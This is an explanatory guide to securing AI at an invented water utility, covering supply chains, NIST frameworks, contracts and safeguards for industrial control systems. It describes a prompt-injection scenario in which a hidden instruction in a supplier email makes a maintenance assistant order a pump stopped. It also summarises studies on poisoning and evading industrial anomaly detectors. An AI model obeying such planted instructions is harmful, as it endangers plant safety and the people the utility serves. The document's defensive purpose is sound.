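| Product and supplier | Pump monitor 3.2, from the pump vendor |
| Model | Anomaly detector, trained by the vendor, no outside base model |
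| Model file | Safetensors format, with its SHA-256 hash and the vendor's signature |
| Training data | Readings from 40 plants, 2019–2025 |
| Data of unknown origin | Failure records from two plants |
| Retraining | Every three months, on customers' readings |
| Code libraries | 63 packages, each with its version and hash |
| Hosting | The vendor's account with a named cloud company |
| List last updated | October 5, 2026 |

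The list would have been useful on March 24. LiteLLM is often installed as a component of another component, so a company can run it without having chosen it. A utility with complete lists could have searched them for the two bad versions in minutes instead of waiting for each vendor to reply. The utility can also use the entry on data of unknown origin to decide what to ask about next.

An SBOM can't show that a listed component is safe. Recorded Future's *Your Supply Chain Breach Is Someone Else's Payday* notes that an inventory isn't enough when attackers add malicious code after developers have saved the genuine source. In the LiteLLM attack, the public source code stayed clean and only the packages on PyPI were malicious. Somebody has to compare the package with the source to find this kind of tampering, as LiteLLM later did for its earlier releases.

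### Renting a model or running it

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers. An operator can instead download a model's weights and run it on its own.

| | Hosted model | Self-run model |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | Prompts and documents leave the utility | Data can stay on site, if the logs and connectors do too |
| Patching | The provider fixes flaws, often within hours | The utility must notice each flaw and fix it |
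| Dependence | The provider can change, reprice or withdraw the model | The utility keeps the file but needs skilled staff |
| Outages | Depends on the provider and the internet link | Depends on the utility's own hardware and power |

Running a model locally doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. Suppose a provider is available 99.5% of the time and the utility's internet link 99.8%. Together, their outages could leave the utility without the model for about 61 hours a year. If the utility instead runs the model on a single server and a failed processor takes four days to replace, that one failure takes the model offline for 96 hours. A second server would help, but it would add cost and maintenance.

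A local model is not necessarily safer either. The LiteLLM attack affected companies that had installed the package themselves without pinning its version, but not LiteLLM's hosted customers. A small utility should probably rent the LLM for its assistant and withhold plant diagrams and other sensitive documents from it. The pump model is better suited to running on site, because a small predictive model may need only an ordinary computer and the pump readings would never have to leave the plant. The utility would still need a safe way to receive updates.

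### Terms to ask for in a contract

Before signing, the utility should ask each AI supplier for:

- a bill of materials with every release, and hashes or signatures for the files
- 30 days' notice before the supplier replaces a model or adds an AI feature, except for urgent security fixes, and time to test the new version beside the old one
- notice within 24 hours of any breach that could affect the utility, including one at the supplier's own suppliers, with a list of the credentials exposed
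- a ban on training models with the utility's data without written permission, and fixed dates for deleting it
- the right to test the product, and to cut off the supplier's access at any time
- a written division of security tasks, with evidence that the supplier has carried out its share
- help with leaving, including a usable copy of the utility's data and continued support while it changes supplier.

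The 30-day and 24-hour periods are starting points for negotiation. A large model provider is unlikely to rewrite its standard terms for one water utility, but the firm that built the assistant has more reason to agree and can pass on the notices it receives. If a supplier won't promise to report breaches, the utility should give that supplier's product only credentials that staff can replace within a day.

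## Selecting controls with NIST's frameworks

The invented utility now has many safeguards, including narrow tools, short-lived tokens, pinned software versions and contract terms. It chose each one to deal with a particular problem, so it can't easily see what it has missed, and an outsider can't easily check whether the safeguards work. NIST's frameworks help with both.

### How the three layers fit together

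NIST's guidance has three layers, each more specific than the one above it. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) covers every kind of AI risk, the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) lists cybersecurity outcomes, and SP 800-53 supplies the controls.

Suppose the utility's managers decide, while applying the AI RMF, that the assistant may open work orders but may not stop a pump without approval. This decision falls under a CSF outcome about limiting access permissions. It leads to SP 800-53 controls such as AC-06, Least Privilege, which the utility carries out by changing the settings of particular accounts.

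| Framework | Function | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Govern | Setting policies and deciding who is accountable for AI risk |
| AI RMF | Map | Working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong |
| AI RMF | Measure | Testing the system and tracking its risks |
| AI RMF | Manage | Deciding which risks to treat first, and treating them |
| CSF 2.0 | Govern | Setting the cybersecurity strategy, policy and responsibilities |
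| CSF 2.0 | Identify | Finding out what the organisation has and what threatens it |
| CSF 2.0 | Protect | Putting safeguards in place |
| CSF 2.0 | Detect | Noticing possible attacks |
| CSF 2.0 | Respond | Acting on an incident |
| CSF 2.0 | Recover | Restoring normal service |

The CSF divides its functions into categories, and those into 106 subcategories, each describing one outcome. PR.AA-05, for example, is an outcome in the Protect function's category on identity and access. In SP 800-53, the letters in a control's identifier show its family (AC is access control), and a second number in brackets, as in SC-07(10), marks an enhancement that strengthens the basic control.

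Most organisations start from a low, moderate or high baseline of SP 800-53 controls, depending on how much harm a failure would do, and then adjust it. The moderate baseline alone has nearly 300 controls and enhancements. NIST's process for choosing a baseline is called the Risk Management Framework, which is easy to confuse with the AI RMF.

NIST has not yet fully linked its frameworks. The draft Cyber AI Profile lists SP 800-53 controls beside the CSF outcomes but leaves out the AI RMF until NIST finishes revising it. Until then, a team has to connect the AI RMF to the outcomes and controls itself. A small utility could do this on one page, listing what each AI system is allowed to decide, who is responsible for it, and which mistakes would be unacceptable.

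### Secure, Defend and Thwart

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, go through the CSF's outcomes and add what is different about AI. They divide the subject into three focus areas:

- Secure is about protecting an organisation's own AI systems, along with the data and suppliers behind them. The maintenance assistant and the pump model both belong here.
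- Defend is about using AI for cybersecurity, for instance to pick out real threats from thousands of alerts, and about the risks of relying on it.
- Thwart is about withstanding attackers who use AI, as in the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility. The invented utility would need this part even if it cancelled both of its AI projects.

Each outcome gets a separate priority in each focus area. A "1" marks the most critical outcomes, which an organisation should normally address immediately if it has the resources, and a "2" marks those to address next. A "3" means "foundational", which Megas and colleagues say does not mean low priority. They describe the ratings as subjective, based on field observations and expert judgement, and expect organisations to adapt them to their circumstances.

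These three outcomes from the Identify function show how the draft works:

| Outcome | Priority for Secure, Defend, Thwart | AI-specific considerations under Secure | SP 800-53 controls listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-07: keep inventories of data | 1, 1, 3 | Record where training data came from and how developers transformed it, because modified data could be a sign of poisoning | CM-12, CM-13, SI-12 |
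| ID.RA-03: identify and record threats | 1, 1, 1 | Allow for attackers who manipulate an LLM into running code, and for unexpected outputs when inputs are unlike the training data | PM-12, PM-16, RA-03, SI-05 |
| ID.RA-07: manage changes and exceptions | 2, 1, 1 | Expect even small changes to create risks that nobody can predict without making the change and testing the result | CA-07, CM-03, CM-04 |

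If the pump model's vendor smooths the vibration readings before training, the inventory kept under ID.AM-07 should record that step as well as list the files. Otherwise, an engineer who later compares the training data with the raw readings can't tell whether a difference came from smoothing or tampering.

The priorities for ID.RA-07 are hard to explain. Megas and colleagues warn about unpredictable changes under Secure, but give the outcome only a 2 there. They rate it 1 under both Defend and Thwart, where they write that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". A utility that followed these ratings might put off testing changes to its own AI systems, even though the draft's best reason for testing applies to those systems.

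### What reviewers told NIST

NIST presented the draft at a workshop on January 14, 2026, and received more than 1,400 comments at the workshop and in writing. NIST reports that participants supported the project but wanted more practical help, especially for smaller organisations. They asked for more examples of AI agents and for use cases in areas such as OT. They also wanted a workbook they could filter, since the draft's tables take up more than 70 pages.

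Some of these requests conflict. Participants also asked NIST not to be too specific, because detailed advice would soon be out of date. Use cases are specific, so NIST may have to publish them separately and update them more often. The later *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) again lists the profile's stability over time among the main themes, along with governance and ideas for use cases.

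The written comments were more critical of the priorities. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an April follow-up session, reviewers found the scheme unclear and asked how NIST had chosen the ratings. NIST now prefers to drop the priorities. It argues that they differ between sectors, may clash with those in other CSF profiles and could soon be out of date. A rating of "3" could also make it harder for a security team to get funding for something its organisation badly needs.

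These are good reasons, but a small utility would face 106 unranked outcomes, and small organisations most needed help. The utility would do better to start from its worst threats and look up the outcomes that address them.

Reviewers also objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which NIST uses where AI changes nothing important. Encrypting a model's weights, for example, is no different from encrypting other stored data. But organisations disagree about what is standard, and the phrase can hide cases where AI does change the risk. NIST would replace it with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified".

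NIST also considered a longer definition that would remind organisations to apply their existing safeguards to AI components, their connections and their outputs, but it preferred a shorter one without the reminder. The longer version would be more useful, because the usual problem is that nobody has extended a standard practice to the AI system. A utility may encrypt all its database backups and still leave an unencrypted copy of its fine-tuned model on a contractor's laptop.

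NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a set of slides from May, lists three options for covering AI agents in the profile: a separate section, additions to every outcome, or additions only where agents matter most. A sample entry for PR.AA-01, the outcome on identities and credentials, advises keeping agents' secrets in an approved vault and out of code, prompts and configuration files. NIST planned to publish the next full draft in 2026, but in December its project page still described the profile as in development.

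### The SP 800-53 overlays

The planned overlays are more practical than the profile because they adapt individual SP 800-53 controls to AI. NIST intends to cover its five use cases in four volumes, with an introductory volume on method. Organisations don't have to use the overlays.

| Volume | What it is for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Explaining the overlays and how NIST develops them | Outline only |
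| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Outline with sample controls |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI, such as an LLM assistant | Concept only |
| IR 8605C | Developing AI systems, drawing on SP 800-218A | Concept only |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, with separate use cases for one agent and for several working together | Concept only |

The project is behind schedule. NIST first hoped to publish a draft overlay in late 2025, then moved the target to between April and June 2026. In May it was still drafting the first two volumes, and the newest document on the project page is the January outline. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The agent overlay comes last in the planned order, and NIST plans to use more than 500 responses to its request for information on agent security in writing it. The utility's assistant would need both the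 generative and the agent overlays, so it will probably have to go into service without either.

NIST's (2026) outline for predictive AI is more immediately useful. One of its two examples closely resembles the pump model. It analyses sensor data to predict failures, opens work orders automatically and learns from the maintenance that proved necessary. The other screens job applicants' résumés. NIST considers training, deployment and maintenance for each, and allows for models that run on site or in another company's cloud.

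NIST gives details for 11 sample controls and names another 48 that it might include. For each of the 11, it states whether the control is already in the moderate baseline, when in the model's life it applies and which attacks in NIST's taxonomy it addresses. Some of the added advice is specific enough to use now:

- Under AC-06, Least Privilege, organisations should consider giving the training process, the running model and any monitoring agent separate identities, each limited to the data and computing resources it needs.
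- Under CM-04, Impact Analyses, they should check how a configuration change affects the model's behaviour as well as its security, because a minor change can alter the outputs significantly.
- Under RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning, they should scan at deployment, after any significant change to the model or its data pipeline, and at regular intervals.
- Under SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration, they should test whether an attacker could extract information about the model or its training data.

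Five of the 11 controls are already in the moderate baseline. NIST doesn't change the requirements of any of them. It adds explanation to all 11 and suggests a setting for one, the timing of scans. An organisation with a good security programme would therefore find much of the overlay familiar.

The outline assumes that the organisation has such a programme and has already put the moderate baseline in place, which a utility with one part-time IT employee almost certainly hasn't. For a large utility whose failure could cut off a city's water, the high baseline may be the right starting point. NIST says it will revisit the assumption. Until then, a small utility should treat the outline as a list of ideas and first make sure that basic controls, such as access reviews and backups, are working.

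The links to attacks also need more work. NIST's advice on SI-04(02), which covers automated monitoring, mentions poisoning and evasion but gives only one attack number, .031, for model extraction. A team searching the outline by number for controls against evasion would miss SI-04(02).

### One threat from start to finish

In the utility's original design, the assistant used one permanent key for every system and could create, edit or delete any work order. An instruction hidden in a supplier's email could make the assistant open an order to stop a main pump.

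In OWASP's 2026 list, the attack begins as Prompt Injection, but it becomes dangerous because of Excessive Agency, so the team starts with that entry. The closest CSF outcome is PR.AA-05, under which an organisation manages access permissions according to least privilege and the separation of duties. The team then picks three SP 800-53 controls from the access control family and writes down what each means for this system:

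| Control | What the utility does | Evidence an assessor would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| AC-02, Account Management | Gives the assistant its own account, with a named owner who reviews it every three months | Dated records of the reviews, and a demonstration of how quickly staff can disable the account |
| AC-03, Access Enforcement | Makes the work-order system hold any order that stops equipment until a supervisor approves it | The rule's settings, approval records for the last three months, and a test order that the system held |
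| AC-06, Least Privilege | Lets the account create orders from fixed fields and reserve parts, and do nothing else | A list of permissions exported from the live system, with a reason for each, and failed attempts to edit and delete an order using the assistant's login |

SP 800-53A, the companion guide to assessing controls, describes three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing. The assessor needs all three here because a supervisor might believe that every pump shutdown needs approval, while the system allows an exception that a contractor added during a storm. The tests should run on a copy of the work-order system so that a failed control doesn't stop a real pump.

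The number of records the assessor checks also matters. Suppose 5% of the orders that stop equipment have gone through without approval. If the assessor picks 20 stop orders at random, the chance of finding at least one unapproved order is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 60 orders, it is about 95%. At three stop orders a day, the utility has around 270 from the last three months, and a simple database query could check them all.

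The three controls limit what the injection can achieve but do not prevent it, and the team should say so in its records. Otherwise, a later reader may see "prompt injection: addressed" and decide it is safe to give the assistant another tool.

### Where the mappings help and where they are loose

OWASP's mapping of its 2026 list to NIST's guidance is most useful as an index. A developer who knows that excessive agency is the problem but has never opened SP 800-53 can use the mapping to find the right family of controls in a few minutes. It also helps developers and auditors see when they are using different names for the same safeguard.

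It is less reliable for choosing an individual control. PR.AA-01 also seems to fit excessive agency, since it deals with the identities and credentials of services. NIST lists 14 controls for it, but AC-06 isn't one of them. A team that used only those 14 could give the assistant a properly managed, fully traceable account that could still delete every work order.

NIST's references to OWASP are looser still. In the draft profile, Megas and colleagues cite OWASP's supply chain entry under Secure for outcomes as different as understanding the organisation's mission, setting its risk tolerance and recording vulnerabilities. Suppliers have some bearing on all of these, but a reference that applies to nearly every outcome doesn't help readers choose controls. The draft also uses OWASP's 2025 numbering, in which the supply chain entry is "LLM03", a number that now refers to Excessive Agency.

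Some risks have no good match in SP 800-53. Its security and privacy controls do little to address a model that confidently gives an engineer the wrong clearance. OWASP's Misinformation entry fits better with the AI RMF's Measure function, under which the utility would test how often the assistant's answers are right. A team that uses only the CSF and SP 800-53 could miss misinformation, which ranked second among the assistant's risks.

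### Common failures

The most familiar failure is a control that is documented but not carried out. For example, the policy may require a review of the assistant's account every three months, but nobody has filled in the form since March. Asking for the last three completed reviews, rather than the policy, will reveal this. Documents can also be out of date. If the firm that built the assistant adds an email tool in an update, the documents for AC-06 may still list two tools, and the utility will pass its review with permissions it never approved. The permission list in the table therefore has to come from the live system.

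Treating the model as ordinary software is a subtler mistake, partly because NIST's approach encourages it. OODA Loop's *NIST’s AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries* reports that Victoria Pillitteri of NIST described AI systems at the January workshop as in many ways "just smart software, fancy software with a little bit extra". This is right for most of the utility's work. The assistant's accounts, servers, logs and backups need the same care as any others, and a team that creates a separate AI security programme will probably duplicate some controls and forget others.

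The comparison doesn't hold for the model itself. A vulnerability scan can find an outdated code library but not a backdoor in the weights. Programmers can often limit the effect of a small change to ordinary code, whereas retraining can change a model's answers to questions nobody thought to test. For SI-03(08), which covers unauthorised commands, the outline advises checking incoming data for them, much as programmers detect SQL injection. That may work for a pump model that should receive only numbers, but it won't work reliably for the assistant, which has to read ordinary text.

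A third kind of failure occurs when companies split responsibility for a control. The utility records access control as the cloud provider's job, but the provider's documents make customers responsible for their own accounts and tokens. Both can be true, and still nobody may be responsible for the assistant's token. The utility should therefore agree with each supplier on who does what for each control, and name the employee responsible for each part left to the utility.

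## Connecting AI to industrial control systems

Many ordinary security controls depend on staff being able to patch a system, restart it or take it offline while they investigate. Staff at a working pumping station often can't do any of these. An AI system connected to industrial equipment therefore needs safeguards that an AI office assistant doesn't, and some of them have to be in the plant, outside the AI.

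### What is different about industrial equipment

A failure in an industrial control system can cause physical harm that staff can't reverse by restoring a backup, which is how they would fix a corrupted billing database. A water main could burst, or customers could drink water that contains an overdose of a treatment chemical.

Plants also keep equipment for decades. The hypothetical utility might have a controller from 2004 that accepts commands from any device on its network, because its designers assumed that only trusted devices would be on that network. CISA and its partners note that older equipment often lacks standard data formats and computing power, which makes it harder to connect to AI. The utility may have to add a gateway to translate the data, and would then have to secure the gateway too.

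Industrial control systems have strict timing requirements. Suppose a controller needs a decision every second, and a model usually responds in a fifth of a second but misses the deadline once in 1,000 times. About 86 of the day's 86,400 decisions would arrive late, and any of them could let a tank overflow. Engineers therefore need to know the longest possible delay, but a vendor may not be able to guarantee a limit if the model runs in the cloud.

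Operators can rarely patch industrial control systems. A pumping station that supplies a hospital may have one maintenance window a year, while the hypothetical pump vendor retrains its model every three months. The utility has to test each of the year's four versions on separate equipment or skip some of them.

Many plants have safety systems that stop equipment when everything else has failed. Engineers keep these systems simple so that they can test and certify them. CISA and its partners warn that AI may not meet the certification standards.

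### The layers of a plant network

Engineers commonly describe a plant's network with the Purdue model, which arranges devices in levels from the machinery up to the head office. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners gives examples of AI at each level, which the table applies to a water utility:

| Level | At a water utility | Where AI can be used |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Pumps, valves and pressure sensors | The sensors supply data for models |
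| 1: Local controllers | The PLC that starts a pump when a tank runs low | Small trained models that flag anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: Local supervision | Operators' screens for one treatment works | Models that warn of early equipment faults |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | The historian, a database of past readings | Predictive maintenance and advice to operators |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Email, work orders and billing | LLMs, agents and analysis of exported plant data |

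Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and LLMs at levels 4 and 5. The utility's maintenance assistant fits this pattern because it runs on the business side. The pump model does a level 3 job but runs in the vendor's cloud, which isn't on the diagram.

Firewalls usually separate the levels. Many plants also have a demilitarised zone (DMZ) between levels 3 and 4. This is a buffer network where each side can leave data for the other without a direct connection. The joint guidance advises operators to route any new connection for AI through their existing DMZ.

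The Purdue model describes how a plant is organised, but a line on the diagram doesn't block traffic. The Swedish newsletter OT-Säkerhet (2026) argues that the model is not a security architecture, and recent attacks support this. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected equipment was on the internet when it shouldn't have been, had a default password or none, and was not separated from the rest of the network.

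New equipment can also bypass the levels. A vibration sensor with its own mobile modem sends data straight from level 0 to a vendor's cloud, without passing through any of the utility's firewalls. The utility should therefore compare the diagram with the traffic on its network and with the devices staff find when they inspect the site.

### Four ways to connect a model

The damage an attacker can do through an AI system depends heavily on how the plant uses the model's output. The four arrangements below are ordered from least to most dangerous.

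| Arrangement | Example | What an attacker who controls the model gains |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of copied data outside the plant | The pump model studies a copy of the historian | A view of operating data, and the power to hide a fault or raise false alarms |
| Advice to an operator | A model recommends slowing a pump, and an operator decides | Influence over a person, especially a busy one |
| Control within fixed limits | A model adjusts pumping by up to 10% | Direct control of equipment, but only within that range |
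| Full automatic control | A model starts, stops and sets every pump | Everything the pumps can do, unless a separate safety system intervenes |

The last two differ mainly in how long staff have to notice an attack. Suppose the utility's customers use 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour and its pumps replace it at the same rate. The storage tank holds 1,200 cubic metres above the level at which customers start to lose pressure. If an attacker takes over a model that can cut pumping by at most 10%, the tank loses 100 cubic metres an hour, and staff have 12 hours to notice. If the model can stop the pumps, the tank loses 1,000 cubic metres an hour, and staff have 72 minutes.

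A bad recommendation from an advisory model does no damage unless an operator accepts it. But operators stop questioning a system that is nearly always right, and an attacker who can alter the sensor readings can make bad advice look sensible. The joint guidance suggests that operators check AI output against another source, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. For example, if a bearing is hot to the touch, an operator has good reason to doubt a model that reports no problem.

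CISA and its partners advise limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators know about them. For systems that only make recommendations, they suggest passing each recommendation through the plant's existing process for approving changes.

Copied data is the right choice for the pump model because a bearing usually fails over days or weeks, so the utility would gain almost nothing by letting the model stop a pump itself. Controlling the grid's frequency is a harder case because it needs responses faster than any person can give. Conventional automation already does this, so an AI system that replaces it must improve on it enough to justify the new risk.

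### One-way links

A plant can share its data without accepting any in return. The strictest way is a data diode, a hardware device with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so an intruder in the vendor's cloud can't send anything back through it.

The joint guidance recommends the same direction of flow but doesn't require special hardware. In its preferred designs, the plant pushes data out, so the AI system has no lasting access to the OT network. A firewall can enforce this and costs less than a diode, but a contractor can carelessly change its settings.

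One-way links are awkward to use because most network software relies on the receiver to confirm that data arrived, and a data diode can't carry the confirmation. The plant has to number its messages or send them more than once so that the receiver can spot gaps. Vendors also can't provide remote support through the link, which they may dislike.

In the utility's original data-flow map, the pump model's alerts returned from the cloud to an operator's screen in the plant. That return path would defeat the purpose of a one-way link. The utility could show the alerts on a separate screen connected only to the office network. Staff also have to bring in new versions of any model that runs inside the plant, and they should scan and test them on isolated equipment first.

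A diode doesn't protect the readings once they have left, and it doesn't stop anyone from falsifying them before they leave.

### Limits, safety shutdowns and manual control

If a model does control equipment, a separate system has to enforce the limits. In the tank example, the pump's controller should enforce the 10% limit by rejecting any command outside the range. An attack that compromised the model would also defeat a limit written into the model's instructions or the vendor's software.

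The controller should limit how fast and how often settings change, as well as their range. Otherwise, an attacker could wear out a pump by switching it between the top and bottom of its permitted range every few seconds. The limits should also account for settings that are safe separately but can be dangerous together, such as a pump at high speed and a closed valve.

Controllers can be compromised too. In the Iranian campaign described earlier, attackers overrode the limits at one site by loading a new file into the controller. An independent safety shutdown is meant for this situation and has its own sensor, simple logic and way to stop the equipment. At the utility, a float switch could cut power to a pump when a tank is nearly full, regardless of any command from the controller or the model. The switch is useful because it shares nothing with them. One false reading would defeat both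 the model and the shutdown if they used the same level sensor, and one stolen laptop would defeat both the shutdown and the pumps' controllers if engineers used it to program them all.

Independent shutdowns sometimes trip when nothing is wrong, and these needless stops can also cause problems. The safe state also differs between machines. When it is unclear whether something is wrong, a pump that adds chlorine should probably stop, while one that supplies fire hydrants should probably keep running.

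The joint guidance suggests that as an operator gains experience, software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection. A utility could sensibly add anomaly detection, but it should keep the fixed setpoints underneath, because engineers can't list in advance the ways a trained detector will fail, as they can for a fixed limit.

CISA and its partners ask for a mechanism that returns the plant to conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails, and for thresholds that define when to switch. For example, the utility might switch off a model that has missed two deadlines in an hour or recommended a setting outside the permitted range.

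Manual control is hard to maintain. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). This figure reflects respondents' beliefs, and many of the other organisations may be able to keep part of a plant running. Even so, this falls far short of what some governments want. OT-Säkerhet reports a trend in seven countries, including the US, the UK and Australia, towards requiring vital production to work without outside systems, in one example for three months.

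A utility whose AI runs in the cloud would lose access to it on the first day of such a period. The utility could test how it would cope by disconnecting its outside links for a planned weekend, with extra staff on site.

### Why a 0.1% false alarm rate is too high

Suppose the invented utility expands its pump model to monitor 200 sensors, checking each one every minute. That makes 200 × 60 × 24 = 288,000 checks a day. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which a vendor might advertise, the utility would get 288 false alarms a day, or one every five minutes.

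If an operator needs ten minutes to investigate each alarm, the false alarms take 48 hours of work a day. The utility would need two people on duty around the clock just to investigate them.

No small utility will pay for that, so the operators adapt. If a real fault occurs once a week, it arrives among 2,016 false alarms, and an operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99.9% of the time. At first, operators check each alarm properly. After a few days they only glance at the readings, then they clear alarms in batches, and eventually someone turns off the sound. They do this because experience has taught them that the system's alarms are almost always false.

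The model's accuracy then hardly matters. If it detects 95% of real faults but staff properly investigate only one alarm in 20, the chance that anyone acts on a real fault is 0.95 × 0.05, or less than 5%. An attacker wouldn't need to fool the model, and one who can disturb a few readings could even trigger extra false alarms for a few weeks before the real attack.

The utility can reduce false alarms in several ways. To get down to two a day, it would need a rate of about one in 144,000 checks, which is a much better figure to put in a contract than "99.9% accurate". It could also require three abnormal checks in a row before raising an alarm. If errors were independent, this would cut false alarms to about one every nine years, but a dirty sensor that is wrong this minute will probably be wrong the next, so the real improvement would be far smaller. The rule also delays every genuine alarm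 by two minutes. Grouping repeated alarms from one sensor into a single notice has fewer drawbacks and probably helps more.

CISA and its partners tell operators to compare how many false alarms they expect with how often real events occur. Vendors usually quote percentages without this comparison.

### Tests of attacks on industrial detectors

Much of the research on such detectors uses data from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It produces five gallons of treated water a minute and has 51 sensors and actuators. Its operators ran it normally for seven days and then carried out 36 attacks over four days, such as falsifying a tank's level reading to make the tank overflow.

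Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, used these data to test how contaminated training data affect anomaly detectors. They added attack readings or noise to supposedly normal readings, then trained 11 detectors on the result. The contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the size of the clean data.

Mixing attack readings into the training data did the most damage, especially to detectors that judge a reading by its distance from its neighbours, probably because it gives later attacks some neighbours. Several simpler methods stayed relatively stable, and neural networks were in between. Adding noise had little effect, though the researchers tried only one strength.

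For a buyer, the most useful finding is that a detector's performance on clean data did not predict how well it withstood contamination. A vendor's best test score is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if an unnoticed intrusion got into the training data. For a model that retrains on three months of readings, 1% of the data is about 22 hours. The utility could ask its vendor to repeat the test by mixing records of past faults into the normal data and measuring how many faults the model then misses.

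These attacks were weaker than a skilled attacker's would be. Ozbek and colleagues didn't design the contamination to exploit a particular detector, and they set the alarm thresholds with clean data, which a real utility might not have. "Stable" here therefore means robust to careless data handling, and perhaps to a careless attacker. One of the stable methods, principal component analysis, failed against purpose-built poisoning in earlier research that they cite.

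Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, studied evasion instead. They slightly altered SWaT's attack readings to make them look normal, and report that detection fell significantly. They then trained new detectors on 112,480 altered readings and on normal readings. These detectors reached 95% accuracy on the original attack data.

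That figure is less impressive given that about 88% of the readings in the test data were normal. A program that always answered "normal" would also have been about 88% accurate. The altered training examples came from the same 36 attacks as the test data, so the result doesn't show how the detectors would handle a new kind of attack.

Attacks are also far more common in the test data than in any real plant. They account for about 12% of the readings in SWaT's attack data. If a detector catches 95% of attack readings and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 99% of its alarms on that data would be genuine. At a plant where one reading in 100,000 comes from an attack, fewer than 1% of the same detector's alarms would be genuine.

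Some detectors catch a high share of attacks but raise mostly false alarms, so a buyer who compares only the share caught could choose the worst one. *SRLR* (2025) compares several detectors on a system that keeps a power grid's frequency steady. One caught every attack, but only about 16% of its alarms were genuine. Two others caught slightly fewer attacks, at least 97%, and about 99% of their alarms were genuine.

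### What the official guidance asks for

CISA and its partners organise their advice under four principles:

- Understand AI. Operators should learn how AI fails, train staff to question its output, and agree with vendors who is responsible for what.
- Consider whether AI belongs in the plant. They should have a clear reason for using it, protect the data it needs, and ask whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection.
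- Establish governance and assurance. They should involve senior leaders as well as engineers, and test the system on equipment built for testing, then on realistic equipment that isn't in service, before it goes near the live process.
- Build in oversight and failsafes. They should record what normal, safe operation looks like, log the AI's inputs and outputs, and add AI failures to their safety procedures and incident plans.

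A vendor should tell its customers if it finds signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, even if no software flaw is involved. This request goes further than ordinary security practice, and the invented utility could add it to its contract with the pump vendor.

The guidance is voluntary, and it acknowledges some of its gaps. International standards for AI mostly assume an IT setting, and nobody yet knows whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for OT. The guidance also doesn't rank its advice. A small utility that could do only three things should probably make the link to the AI one-way, keep the independent shutdowns and practise running without the AI. These measures work whether the AI fails by accident or because of an attack.

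NIST's main guide to OT security is SP 800-82. The latest final edition is Revision 3, by Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023). NIST released a draft of Revision 4 on September 21, 2026, and took comments until November 30. According to NIST's announcement, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), the draft follows the structure of CSF 2.0, adds water and wastewater systems to its introduction to OT sectors, and expands its guidance on keeping inventories and monitoring networks.

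It also has new advice on protecting management functions and on zero trust, which means checking every request rather than trusting a device because it is on the internal network. Both matter for AI. An attacker who reaches the computers that manage a plant's controllers can use them to remove the limits on a model. Zero trust is harder to apply to a controller from 2004, which would need a gateway to check identities for it.

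The announcement's list of changes doesn't include AI, although in January NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) had proposed new guidance on AI, machine learning and behavioural anomaly detection. A utility should check whether the final edition of the OT guide covers these topics.

The planned critical infrastructure profile is meant to cover it directly. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, the April paper that proposes the profile, list stringent requirements that it will address. They don't define these requirements, but the terms have fairly settled meanings in engineering:

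- Deterministic behaviour means that the same input always produces the same output. Engineers can then repeat a test or reconstruct a failure.
- Explainability means that people can find out why the system gave a particular answer.
- Graceful degradation means that a system loses abilities gradually. If the pump model lost its temperature sensor, it would say so and continue with vibration and pressure.
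- Fail-safe operation means that a failure leaves the equipment in a safe state.

A deterministic system isn't necessarily safe. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, and a tiny change in a reading may produce a very different output. Sheh and Stanley's examples partly address this. One is a plant monitoring system that watches for conditions outside the model's verified range. The utility could do this now by recording each reading's minimum and maximum in the training data and marking the model's output as unreliable whenever a reading falls outside those limits.

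The paper is two pages long and sets no thresholds. A vendor can't comply with "graceful degradation" until somebody specifies how much ability the system may lose and how quickly it must warn the operator. As of early December 2026, NIST doesn't appear to have published a draft of the profile. The web page for NIST's *Concept Note* invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will advise on the profile.

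### Should language models control equipment?

CISA and its partners advise strongly against letting LLMs make safety decisions in OT, partly because an LLM can invent a reading. Developers usually build some randomness into LLMs, so the same situation may produce different commands. Response times also vary, and engineers can't test every input because the input can be any text. If some of that text comes from an outside source, an attacker could use prompt injection to influence equipment such as a pump.

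There are also reasonable arguments for connecting LLMs to control systems. Conventional control software handles only the situations its programmers foresaw. An operator facing an unfamiliar combination of alarms at 3 a.m. may have a 400-page manual and nobody to call, while an LLM could read the manual and the alarm history in seconds. Tired people also invent explanations and skip steps, so LLMs should be compared with how operators actually perform on a night shift. Models are improving quickly, so a rule based on their current error rate may soon be too strict.

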